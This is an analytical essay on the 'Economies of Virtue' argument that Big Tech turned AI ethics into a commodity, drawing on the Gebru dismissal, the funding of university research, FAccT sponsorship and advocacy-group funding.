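# "Economies of Virtue": the argument that Big Tech turned AI ethics into a commodity

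## Where the critique came from

AI ethics is the field of research and professional practice concerned with whether automated systems treat people fairly, who is responsible for the harm they do, and how much outsiders can find out about how they work. Thao Phan, Jake Goldenfein, Monique Mann and Declan Kuch published the article "Economies of Virtue: The Circulation of 'Ethics' in Big Tech" online in November 2021. They argued that Big Tech, meaning companies on the scale of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, had turned ethics into something to buy, sell and accumulate, and that universities supplied much of it. They extended the argument a year later in an anthology with almost the same title.

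### The techlash and the findings of bias

The "techlash" was the public and political turn against Big Tech in the 2010s. The anthology *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) traces it to November 2013, when Adrian Wooldridge wrote in *The Economist* that the public mood was shifting against Silicon Valley's elite. The grievances at that stage included the industry's part in material inequality, repeated privacy failures, tax breaks and even the flop of Google Glass, Google's computerised spectacles.

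The scandals that most people now connect with the word "techlash" came later. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) starts with the fraudulent stories that spread on social media during the 2016 US presidential election. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that profiled voters, had secretly collected data on millions of Facebook users to target them with political advertising. The public also learned that year that Google was writing software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense under Project Maven, and that the data company Palantir was building tools to help the immigration authorities deport people. By the end of 2018, Oxford Dictionaries and the *Financial Times* had picked "techlash" as one of their words of the year.

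Alongside the scandals, a series of research findings bore more directly on the companies' products. Many of those products use machine learning, which derives its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them. If the past decisions in the data were discriminatory, a system that learns from them will tend to repeat the pattern, even if nobody intends it. In March 2013 Latanya Sweeney, the founder of Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, published a study of Google's advertising system. She found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up ads suggesting an arrest record more often than searches for names common among white Americans. Three years later the news organisation ProPublica examined an algorithm used in US criminal courts and reported, as Green recounts, that it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.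 *Economies of Virtue* (2021), by Phan and her co-authors, begins from findings of this kind. Its first sentence is "Big Tech knows it has an ethics problem", and the first study it cites is Sweeney's.

The companies' response took the form of ethics partly for commercial reasons. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Microsoft both warned investors in filings to the US securities regulator that products people judged unethical could damage their reputation and finances. The choice also reflected a belief about what had caused the harms. Green writes that many people in the industry and in universities blamed inattention. They thought that engineers lacked training in ethical reasoning and that engineering lacked ethical principles. Someone who blamed monopoly power, or a business model that depends on collecting data about everyone, would have asked for different remedies, mostly legal ones. The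 word "ethics" also had several meanings. *Too Big a Word* (2020), from the New York research institute Data & Society, found four overlapping meanings in the industry's use of it, and Green lists four that are in tension with one another: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance.

Statements of principle multiplied quickly. Of the 36 prominent AI principles documents in one analysis that Green cites, 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A broader count in 2019 came to 84 sets of guidelines, and the inventory used in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network* (Steinhoff, 2023) had reached 167 by early 2020. The three counts follow different rules and do not form one series, but the upward trend is clear.

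### From a workshop to a conference

The academic field is older than most of those documents. Its technical branch goes back at least to 2011, when Cynthia Dwork and colleagues circulated "Fairness Through Awareness". The paper drew on political theory, including that of John Rawls, and proposed a mathematical definition of fairness under which a system that classifies people should treat similar people similarly. Lawyers and social scientists soon took up the same questions. In 2013 Kate Crawford urged data scientists to work with social scientists and learn qualitative methods, and New York University held a conference on "governing algorithms". The following year Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst released a long analysis of how data mining can produce discrimination that the law would recognise. In February 2014 a coalition of American civil rights organisations published principles for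 the era of big data, and a White House report that year named discrimination among the risks.

In 2014, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FATML) gave the technical researchers a regular meeting place. Its organisers wanted to handle these problems with "computationally rigorous methods". The workshop ran until 2018, when a larger conference, FAT*, began to bring the computer scientists together with social scientists and lawyers. FAT* became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019 and was renamed the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in 2020. It is now the main academic meeting on AI ethics. Universities also expanded their work in the field. In 2017 alone, new institutes or programmes opened at New York University, at Princeton, and jointly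 at MIT and Harvard, and Green cites a crowdsourced list of more than 300 courses on technology ethics.

Most of this chronology comes from Phan and colleagues, and it only partly supports their case. Technology companies were present from the start. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft when she wrote her 2013 piece, and companies went on to fund research and help pay for the conferences. But the early work on bias appeared before the main wave of corporate principles, and some of it, especially Sweeney's, embarrassed the companies it studied. The field did not begin as corporate public relations, and the anthology's editors do not claim it did. They write that industry support has "unquestionably" enabled a great deal of good independent scholarship, and they object to what became of the field once companies had a use for it.

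People also disagree about who belongs to the field. Phan and her co-editors include Safiya Noble's research on racism in search engines in their history of AI ethics. But when Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in an AI ethics group at MIT, attacked "ethical AI" as an industry strategy in December 2019, Noble endorsed the attack, and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin remarked that many critics of technology do not describe their own work as ethical AI. Green thinks the disagreement is about scope, because some people use "tech ethics" for the whole public argument over technology's effects, while others use it only for the narrower efforts, usually led by industry, that carry the label. The claim that AI ethics serves companies is nearly true by definition in the narrow sense, but in the broad sense it is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

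### Ethics washing

By 2018, critics who suspected that the new principles were mostly for show were calling them "ethics washing", after "greenwashing", the word for empty environmental claims. Ben Wagner called ethics "an escape from regulation" in the title of an early essay on the subject that year. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) summarises the criticism as the claim that companies use the idea and practice of ethics to wash away concerns about their behaviour. Companies can also go "ethics shopping", choosing from dozens of lists of principles the one that constrains them least while still letting them appear to work for the common good.

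The philosopher Thomas Metzinger supplied the best-known case in 2019. He had served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members included four ethicists and many industry representatives. His job was to work out "red lines", things that AI applications should never do. According to Green, industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had the red lines taken out, and Metzinger came to see the industry's ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. This is one member's account, and it concerns a document from a public body rather than a company. Still, it describes a specific event, the removal of a list of prohibitions, whereas much of the writing on ethics washing relies on tone and timing.

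Green compares the episode with a meeting of biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California in the 1970s, when the public was calling for a say in genetic engineering. The organisers kept the most controversial applications, biological warfare and human genetic engineering, off the agenda, and the participants recast what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. According to the historical work Green relies on, the scientists acted more from self-interest than altruism, since giving up nothing would have invited strict regulation from outside, though many people remember Asilomar as a model of scientific self-restraint.

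His own definition of ethics washing is that a company adopts the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, without committing itself to ethical behaviour. A company can meet one part of this definition without the other. It might publish principles purely to keep legislators away, then find that its staff hold it to some of them. Or it might sincerely believe in its principles and still change nothing. Metzinger's evidence is about motive, so it does not settle how companies behave.

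The charge has drawn objections from two sides. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing ethics and moral philosophy altogether because companies misuse them. Steinhoff accepts that ethics washing happens but thinks it cannot fully explain AI ethics. Academics, charities, grassroots groups and small firms also do AI ethics, and some of them are in open conflict with Big Tech. Research on greenwashing also suggests that audiences are not so easily fooled. If ethics washing persuades few people and outsiders do much of the work in AI ethics, it is worth asking what everyone involved gains from that work. Phan and her co-authors had already approached the subject this way.

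### Capital and commodities

Their vocabulary comes from political economy, and its two main terms are "commodity" and "capital". A commodity is something people produce in order to exchange it. A loaf of bread is a commodity if someone bakes it to sell rather than for the family supper. Its price depends on what buyers will pay, which may not match how much good the bread does anyone. Capital, in the definition that Steinhoff takes from Karl Marx, is value that its owner invests in producing commodities in order to end up with more value. Marx wrote the cycle as M–C–M′: the owner puts money into a commodity, then sells the commodity for a larger sum. Whether something is a commodity or capital depends on its role at the time. A bag of flour is a commodity when the miller sells it, and becomes part of the baker's capital once the baker has bought it to make bread for sale.

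The 2021 article states that Big Tech turned ethics into "a form of capital", which it explains as "a transactional object external to the organisation" and one of the things a capitalist has to "tame and procure". Day (2022) quotes these passages in *Economies of Virtue*, a write-up of a reading group's discussion of the article. The article calls the arrangement in which this happens an "economy of virtue" and defines it as "a marketplace of ethical skills, signals and knowledge" (quoted in Steinhoff). Universities, research institutes, consultancies and the companies' own ethics boards produce for this marketplace.

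In the anthology's introduction, Phan and the same three colleagues shift to the language of commodities. They describe the "reification of ethics into commodity forms", where reification means treating an activity or a relationship as if it were a thing. Research, researchers and their reputations can all become commodities in this sense. The change is mainly one of emphasis, because the article had already described ethics as an object that a company procures from outside, which is something like a commodity. Calling ethics a commodity rather than capital draws attention to the people who make it and the terms on which they part with it, and away from the company that holds it and expects a return.

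### The article and the anthology

Of the four authors, Phan works in feminist science and technology studies, Goldenfein in law, Mann in criminology and Kuch in the sociology of science and technology; none is a computer scientist. They wrote the article for a forum on Big Tech in *Science as Culture*, a journal devoted to the social study of science. Kean Birch, who put out the call for contributions, wanted to analyse the companies' economic dominance and "the backlash this has engendered". In the call, Birch also welcomed full papers but told authors that these would go through normal review, which suggests a lighter procedure for the shorter forum pieces. For that reason, the article is best read as a framework with illustrations.

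"Economies of Virtue" went online on 4 November 2021 with the provisional page numbers 1–15, so some later writers cite it with that year and those pages. The print version is on pages 121–135 of volume 31, issue 1. The same issue opens with the forum's introduction, *Big Tech* (2022), by Birch and Kelly Bronson, dated 2 January 2022.

The anthology *Economies of Virtue: The Circulation of 'Ethics' in AI* grew out of a workshop under the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Economies of virtue* programme, which asked who funds research into AI ethics and how an industry-led agenda affects researchers' independence. The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam published the book free of charge; the release notice, *OUT NOW*, by jasmin (2022), is dated 12 December 2022. The book contains seven essays, including a reprint of Ochigame's, and two interviews. The contributors reviewed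 one another's chapters instead of using anonymous peer review. Several write about their own time in company-funded posts, so much of the book is testimony.

The editors also apply the argument to themselves. A grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from the Academy, whose money comes mainly from the Australian government and its own fellows, funded the workshop. Phan and colleagues report that their universities expected them to bring in funding, and that they had noticed AI, "especially the ethical dimensions of AI", was "eminently fundable".

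## How ethics becomes a form of capital

Phan and her co-editors noticed the demand for AI ethics when they were searching for grants. They try to explain where that demand comes from and what people gain by meeting it.

### What the market trades

The article describes the goods on offer as "ethical skills, signals and knowledge", which are different kinds of things. A researcher who can test a recruitment program for bias has a skill, and her published results are knowledge. Her name on a company's advisory board is mostly a signal, because outsiders take it to mean that someone respectable has looked at the company's work, whether or not anyone there takes her advice. A chapter of the anthology by Tsvetelina Hristova and Liam Magee deals with a more tangible product. It studies the committees that write international technical standards, where, according to the anthology's editors, ethics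 becomes "a literal exportable commodity".

*Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, a 2024 conference paper by Parviainen, reduces the market to two parties, with technology companies as buyers and university ethics labs as suppliers. She calls what the labs supply "virtue capital", roughly a reputation for ethical seriousness that its holder can exchange for money, positions or legitimacy. Her version is easier to follow than the original argument but leaves out consultancies and the companies' own ethics boards.

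A company that pays for a professor's lab gets to be associated with her but does not usually own her opinions, so "buying" is a loose word for what happens. The association is worth having only if other people believe she is independent. Parviainen makes this point when she writes that virtue capital relies on the autonomy of highly ranked scholars. She thinks this also explains why companies often give money to a scholar's university rather than directly to the scholar, which researchers find easier to defend.

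### One study, followed round the circuit

Suppose a computer scientist at a public university finds that a widely sold recruitment program ranks women below men with the same qualifications. She presents the study at FAccT, other researchers cite it, and journalists call her. The company that makes the program invites her to a workshop, then offers her university a three-year grant for research on fair hiring that comes with a part-time post at the company. Phan and her co-editors describe this pattern more generally, with scholarly work on ethics becoming a way to get industry money, platforms and appointments.

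Her university is pleased because the grant counts as income and the partnership goes into its reports as evidence of "impact", the word universities use for effects outside academia. The editors write that universities also value research to the extent that they can turn it into metrics for the international rankings, and that a good ranking brings in fees from overseas students. A well-cited study can therefore earn the university money indirectly, even if no company pays for it.

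The company mentions the project in its annual report on responsible AI. When legislators propose mandatory audits of hiring software, its lobbyists cite the project as a sign that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Customers worried about discrimination lawsuits renew their contracts. If all this works, the company has gone through Marx's cycle, putting money into ethics and ending up with more than it would otherwise have had. Some of the gain pays for the next project, and the researcher's doctoral students apply to work on it.

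Nobody in this story has to be cynical. The bias was real, the researcher reported it honestly, and the company may well have corrected the rankings. The least supported part is the company's return, which depends on the assumption that the legislators and customers are impressed.

The researcher's reasons for taking part are easier to understand. Parviainen quotes a passage from page 130 of the article, where taking part is said to make "a great deal of sense" because researchers can criticise technology companies "while properly resourced" and also satisfy their institutions. She applies the passage to university researchers in general and says the arrangement could be called a win-win. But the passage is about taking part "from this position", and it ends with the claim that the resulting reputational resources are "cashed out by Big Capital, but not Big Tech". That doesn't fit a researcher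 whose lab Google pays for, since Google would then be cashing out. It is a much better fit for someone with a different patron, such as a foundation built on a fortune from another industry. The passage is probably about a narrower group than Parviainen assumes, and it is a poor defence of taking Big Tech's money.

### Why the effect has to stay small

The researcher in the imagined study might recommend that engineers rebalance the data the program learns from, which would take them a month. Or she might conclude that no program should rank job applicants and that the company should withdraw the product. The first conclusion is more likely to get her a second grant.

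Phan and her co-editors turn this guess into a general rule and call it a contradiction. They write that ethics commodities of high value "only acquire and sustain value through having limited 'ethical effects'". As with the loaf of bread, what a thing sells for (its exchange value) can differ from what it does for its owner (its use-value), but bread that fed nobody would soon stop selling. The obvious use of ethical advice is to make the buyer behave better, yet advice that did this thoroughly would cost the buyer money. The editors suggest that it is useful in other ways, because it gives the company a reputation that shields it from criticism of how it makes its profits and gives researchers an incentive to take the field in directions the company likes.

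Steinhoff thinks ethics and profit are opposed, and points out that Marx and the free-market economist Milton Friedman reached the same conclusion from opposite ends of politics. Friedman held that if an executive's "social responsibility" means anything, it means acting against the interests of his employers. This seems too strong as a description of how companies work. A biased recruitment program exposes its customers to lawsuits, so fixing it may well pay. Ethics and profit conflict only when acting on ethical advice would cost a company more than it would gain, including in reputation.

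The limit is therefore a matter of degree, although the editors' "only" implies that it is absolute. The earlier article was more careful, stating in a sentence Steinhoff quotes that attempts to reconcile ethics with profit "usually" end with ethical products shaped to what customers or business users want. There is also a lower limit, because a researcher who never found anything wrong would have no reputation to lend.

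The editors also make the bolder claim that the more ethics circulates as a commodity, the less ethical work it can do. This does not follow from the first claim. If ten thousand employers use the recruitment program, an easy correction that its maker willingly adopts could help more applicants than a radical critique that nobody acts on.

### The dismissal of Timnit Gebru

The editors' main evidence for the contradiction is what happened to Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. The paper warned about the energy used in training, the prejudices in the training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent output for understanding.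 Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied with conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December 2020 she said on Twitter that Google had fired her for that email and cut off her account.

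Google said Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, told staff that the paper had reached Google's reviewers a day before its deadline, although the company asked for two weeks. He said the paper ignored recent work on making the models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions and had accepted her decision to leave. A manager told her that she was leaving immediately because parts of her email were inconsistent with what Google expected of its managers. Members of her team replied that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule. The paper was published at FAccT in March 2021.

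Phan and her co-editors take the episode to show that when ethics "fundamentally challenges business models", the posts and status that a company offered in exchange disappear. Both sides' accounts partly support this. Google objected to a paper criticising a technology it was building, and the quarrel over that paper led to Gebru's departure. But both accounts also give a role to the email, which was about how Google treated its staff. And the paper was not an obvious threat to Google's business model. Its recommendations included weighing the environmental and financial costs first and documenting the training data carefully, neither of which would require Google to give up search or advertising. Either Google tolerates much less criticism than the editors' wording implies, or the dispute was largely about who controls what its employees publish.

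The reading group whose discussion Day wrote up suggested a narrower rule, that a company's researchers may perhaps criticise Big Tech in general as long as they leave their own employer's new technology alone. Gebru's earlier career fits this fairly well. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini published "Gender Shades", which showed that face-analysis programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and a Chinese company misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM then improved their programs. Google hired Gebru that same year, so the effect of her research on its competitors' products evidently didn't deter it.

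She kept her standing after losing the job. "Stochastic Parrots" became one of the best-known papers in the field, and in December 2021 she founded her own institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, with money from charitable foundations. What Parviainen calls virtue capital kept its value with other buyers. This looks much like the situation in the page 130 passage, where someone other than Big Tech cashes out.

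### Whether the claim could be shown false

One case shows that a company can react this way, but not how often companies do. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company, but her dismissal grew out of the same dispute, so it hardly counts as a second case. A researcher with experience in both universities and industry told Steinhoff that between about 2010 and 2020 the interests of some technology companies and their academic critics had moved in parallel, like tectonic plates, until one slid under the other.

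Dismissals also make news more often than other outcomes. Few people hear about it when an employer takes a researcher's advice, which makes the editors' claim look stronger than it is. But researchers who drop a topic before anybody objects also go unnoticed, and that makes the claim look weaker. It is hard to say which effect matters more.

A bigger problem is that almost any outcome can be made to fit the claim. If a company keeps a critic on, her criticism must have been harmless. If it dismisses her, she went too far. If it changes a product because of her work, the change can't have affected the business model. Testing the claim would require deciding beforehand what counts as a threat, perhaps by the share of revenue that a recommendation would put at risk, and then following funded researchers above and below that line for some years to see who kept their grants and posts. Finding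 no difference between the groups would be strong evidence against the claim. It would also weaken the claim if a company gave up a profitable product on its ethicists' advice and then promoted them. The editors draw no such line, so for now their rule is a plausible generalisation supported by one vivid example.

### What this adds to ethics washing

Biopolitical Philosophy's August 2026 blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* still makes the simpler accusation that companies hire AI ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest projects while refusing any change that would slow development or affect the bottom line. This account attributes nearly everything to the company's motives.

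Phan and her colleagues argue that researchers need to build careers and universities need funding, so both have reasons to supply ethics to companies even when they sincerely want those companies to change. Critics can also come to depend on the industry. The anthology quotes the philosopher Lily Hu, who calls the institutions of ethical tech "parasitic" on the industry's continual moral failures, and the writer Ben Tarnoff, who describes the techlash as "a mass credentialing event for a new class of experts".

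Exposing the deceivers should help if the problem is deception, but if it is dependence, honest people in the same posts would face the same pressures, and the remedy has to address who funds the research. The argument is weaker on funding. Members of the reading group told Day that they wanted to hear more about other sources of money, and they doubted that "untainted" money exists. They also pointed out that some of this research costs very little, since a philosopher on an ordinary university salary can write about AI without a grant. The pressure presumably falls hardest on researchers who need expensive computing or whose contracts are about to run out.

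Steinhoff is not persuaded that Phan and her colleagues have moved far beyond the idea of ethics washing. He argues that if companies gain only the appearance of virtue, AI ethics is still little more than an attempted trick, and he proposes that companies also gain research they can use. This criticism is fair about the companies' side of the exchange. But Phan and her colleagues' main contribution is to show how outsiders come into line with Big Tech's goals whatever their own aims, and Steinhoff grants that they do show this.

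### Whether to give up on ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues against giving up on ethics, even if it sells best when it changes little. She thinks people who bash ethics have accepted the companies' idea of it as a set of ready-made devices, such as ethics boards and self-governance schemes. In her view, they then mistakenly treat moral philosophy as a public relations front, set it against political organising as if people had to choose, and dismiss it as ivory-tower theorising about problems that need practical answers. Bietti understands ethics as inquiry into what people ought to do, which can examine any practice, including a company's ethics board. An ethics board might ask whether facial recognition software makes more mistakes with Black faces, while someone engaged in ethics in her sense would also ask whether the police should be using the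 software at all.

Her objection doesn't defeat the economy-of-virtue argument, which in one respect depends on her distinction. A critic who complains that commodified ethics has too little ethical effect must have some idea of what a proper effect would be, and that idea can't come from the market. The anthology's editors borrow Bietti's description of ethics as an inquiry that aims at a better world, and write that many people would not object to the label "AI ethics" if it meant that.

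Phan and her co-editors also disagree with the bashers. They think it is very rarely true that AI ethics does "nothing at all", which is the answer they expect from campaigners or regulators, but the effects they have in mind are mostly bad. In their view, AI ethics as Big Tech uses it "does worse than nothing" because it helps business carry on as usual, and they quote another critic's charge that it hoards expertise and money that could do more good elsewhere. They want people to study the effects of ethics and ask whose interests those effects serve.

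Van Maanen goes further than Bietti. He agrees that a company's use of ethics is different from ethics itself, but he thinks the usual way of doing ethics, which is to write lists of principles, makes it easy to misuse. A principle such as fairness is detached from any particular case, so a company can adopt it without deciding anything about a product. He proposes asking questions instead, three of which he adapts from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. Who is doing what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He adds a fourth question, which is whom to work with to find the answers.

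Applying the principle of fairness to the recruitment program leads to a corrected ranking, while Van Maanen's questions draw attention to the employers who bought the program, the applicants who never learn why they were rejected, and the trade unions that might take up their case. He would call this politics, and he advises ethicists to replace "ethics" with "politics" on their business cards because he thinks public relations departments will find politics harder to co-opt.

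Bietti could reply that these are legitimate ethical questions, in which case she and van Maanen disagree mainly about terminology. The economy-of-virtue argument raises a harder problem for van Maanen, who mentions academic funding as a possible cause of ethics washing but does not examine it. If researchers depend on companies for money and posts, renaming their work will not change that. A company that can sponsor a centre for AI ethics can also sponsor one for data politics, and it will have the same reasons to renew the grant or let it lapse.

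## Universities, conferences and advocacy groups as suppliers

Many researchers will take company money to study AI ethics, partly because other funders have become less generous.

### Why suppliers take part

Phan and her co-editors write that Australian government schemes offer less research funding than they did a decade ago, give most of it to universities that are already wealthy, and favour research with commercial uses. The most prestigious award for early-career scholars has an average success rate of 17 per cent. Many university staff are also on insecure contracts, which makes it harder for them to be choosy about who funds their work.

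The editors' own A$9,000 grant paid for catering, copy-editing and some assistance, but they thought its main value was prestige. Having a grant let them ask other people to donate time, and gave them permission to reclaim some of their own time from the university. But the grant was mostly public money, and a publicly funded research centre later helped pay for the book, so how easily they raised funds isn't evidence of corporate influence. Universities' need for income would probably push people towards fashionable topics even without Big Tech's money.

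Lily Hu, who called ethical tech institutions "parasitic" on the industry's failures, argues that the industry also depends on these institutions. As the editors summarise her, companies use AI ethics to deflect demands for political change, while advocacy groups gain resources and standing from partnerships with companies. She points to FAccT researchers who discuss collaborations at company-sponsored cocktail parties. Any profession that deals with harm depends on it in a weak sense, as oncologists depend on cancer. The dependence Hu describes is more troubling because the company that causes the harm may also pay the person who studies it, so it matters how often that happens.

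### Gifts and grants to universities

In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Two months later Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a joint $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Ochigame, the former MIT researcher, adds that a Microsoft grant helped start Data & Society, and that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid part of the costs of New York University's AI Now Institute. The payments alone don't show what the recipients would have studied without them.

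In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare Big Tech's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argue that the money helps a company look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, shape the questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics it can use. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point worked for Big Tech or received money or an award from it. That criterion is broad, since a job that ended ten years ago counts as much as a current grant. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites the same work as finding that a large majority of a narrower group, AI ethics faculty at top-ranked American departments, had received funding.

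The tobacco comparison is useful mainly for showing how companies can use research they fund. According to Young and colleagues, cigarette companies paid for research on other possible causes of cancer, such as heredity, and their lawyers then cited the results as independent evidence that the link with smoking was uncertain. The scientists didn't have to falsify anything. Young and colleagues see a parallel in Jack Dorsey's testimony to the US House of Representatives when he ran Twitter. He referred to work by an MIT lab and an organisation called Cortico as if it were independent, although Twitter had been collaborating closely with both.

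Medicine also has much better evidence that funding affects results. Reviews of clinical trials have repeatedly found that trials funded by drug companies are more likely than others to favour the sponsor's product. This comparison is possible because many trials address similar questions, with and without company money. It is much harder in AI ethics, where two papers seldom address the same question.

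More recent studies cover fields close to AI ethics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from across AI. It found that Big Tech-funded work was becoming less prominent at the top conferences while its influence on citations grew, and that industry-funded papers relied less and less on research without industry funding. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that consistent collaboration with industry and funding from it were concentrated among a small number of academics. If AI ethics is similar, most researchers may have had some tie to industry, while a few have most of the lasting ones. Conference organisers worried about influence would then do better to look closely at those few than to treat everyone as compromised.

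One anecdote offers more direct evidence of a changed research agenda than any of these counts. Ochigame once asked Cynthia Dwork, lead author of "Fairness Through Awareness", how she had come to the subject. By his account, she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, but her managers at Microsoft also encouraged the work because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. If that is right, a commercial interest helped to produce one of the field's founding papers and pushed research towards the study of discrimination, a problem that civil rights groups wanted companies to take seriously.

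### Sponsors at FAccT

Young and colleagues object that companies responsible for some of the industry's worst ethical problems also sponsor FAccT and pay the salaries of many of its organisers. Their main example is a paper accepted by the conference in 2021, in which a team at Northeastern University audited software from Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics funded the team and gave it access to source code, and the team agreed to test only criteria that the company specified. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive, who was listed last, a place that often goes to the senior researcher.

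Some cooperation was unavoidable, since outsiders couldn't have read the code without the company's consent. The agreed scope is the bigger problem. This doesn't mean the audit's results were wrong, but an audit can be accurate on every point it covers and still leave out those that would have embarrassed the company. A customer who hears that academics have checked the product is unlikely to ask what they left out.

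In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, commissioned by the conference's executive committee, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report that sponsors gave $365,000 in 2022, when the conference cost $786,500. Companies supplied 71 per cent of the sponsorship, or about a third of the total cost. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and a foundation called Luminate gave $75,000 each. This is a fairly mixed list for computer science, where a survey of 25 leading conferences found no non-profit organisation or government science agency among the ten biggest sponsors.

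Barocas and Hildebrandt estimate that without sponsors, registration fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of essential costs. The essential items they list add up to $50,000 less than the total they give, so the gap was probably nearer $150,000. A one-off gift of $223,000 from the ACM would have covered either shortfall that year. Sponsorship mattered more for who could attend, because the conference spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants, slightly more than it collected in registration fees.

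A list of donations is also a poor guide to influence. Eighteen of the 72 members of the steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, and seven of them had ties to Microsoft, which gave only $5,000, the smallest contribution. Barocas works for Microsoft Research, and the review acknowledges his conflict of interest. The committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors in 2022, yet the conference took $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. The reviewers worried that such votes may exclude only companies that have recently been in the news.

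The reviewers proposed that no sponsor should provide more than 20 per cent of the sponsorship and that the conference should set quotas for industry money. Neither limit appears in FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* as it stood in August 2026. Under the statement, sponsors have no say over papers or speakers and can't earmark their contributions, which go into a common fund. Two objections from steering committee members force a vote on a sponsor. FAccT has adopted the reviewers' disclaimer that taking an organisation's money does not mean endorsing it. Sponsors who pay $30,000 or more still get access to a database of attendees who have agreed to share their contact details, which is useful for recruitment.

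The rules guard against a sponsor interfering with the programme, but they can do little about questions that researchers never raise. Young and colleagues cite a survey of 60 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers in which one respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

Opinion at the FAccT conference is divided over corporate funding. At the 2025 town hall meeting, a member who raised concerns about it received a standing ovation. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) report in *Taking Stock at FAccT* that, in an online poll they ran that summer, 34 per cent agreed that big corporations should not sponsor the conference and 43 per cent disagreed. Seventy-two per cent opposed a proposal to rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees. People evidently find it easier to support independence than to give up travel grants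 for it, though the 128 participants were volunteers and the percentages may not hold for the whole community.

### Advocacy groups

Digital rights groups claim to represent the people whom technology harms, so their approval may be worth more to a company than an academic's. In *Tech money in civil society* (2022), Goldenfein and Mann traced Big Tech's funding of these groups. They also co-wrote the original "Economies of Virtue" article, and Mann helps to run a privacy group.

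Some of the money comes as direct donations and some through class actions (lawsuits on behalf of many people). When millions of users each have a claim worth very little, the two sides may agree to give the settlement money to organisations that work on the problem the lawsuit is about, an arrangement called *cy pres*. One such case concerned Beacon, a Facebook programme that disclosed what users did on other websites. The settlement created the Digital Trust Foundation, which gave $200,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology, $100,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and nearly $840,000 to Data & Society.

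These payments are not much like gifts, because a court had to approve the settlement and Facebook couldn't take the money back if a recipient criticised it. But companies help negotiate the terms, so a group that hopes to benefit from the next settlement has some reason to stay acceptable to both sides. Goldenfein and Mann cautiously conclude that long-term financial relationships make it less clear whose interests the groups share. To show that money changed a group's position, researchers would have to compare what funded and unfunded groups said about the same bill before and after the payments. *Platform governance and civil society organisations* (Siapera, 2025) lists funding and relations with platforms among the practical problems that make such groups less effective. This is consistent with the concern that funding influences them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of company money.

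### Accounts from inside

Ochigame worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab under its director, Joichi Ito. The lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues thought courts should not use the algorithms at all, but the Partnership's draft treated the matter as technical and set minimum requirements for responsible use.

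The researchers urged Ito to leave the Partnership. He agreed with much of their criticism and complained privately to a billionaire that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed. The final statement did add that many experts opposed jailing anyone based on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame quotes emails from the time, so this account is better evidence than one from memory.

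It is less clear that money explains what happened. Ito's ethics projects drew on a $27 million fund, most of it from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Ochigame thought this funding left Ito free to quit the Partnership. By Ochigame's account, none of the big companies in the Partnership sold the bail algorithms. Ito may have valued access to executives more than any particular grant, and Ochigame saw him raise moral concerns with wealthy people while asking them for money. Ochigame gives no count to support his wider claim that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the technology lobby's agenda.

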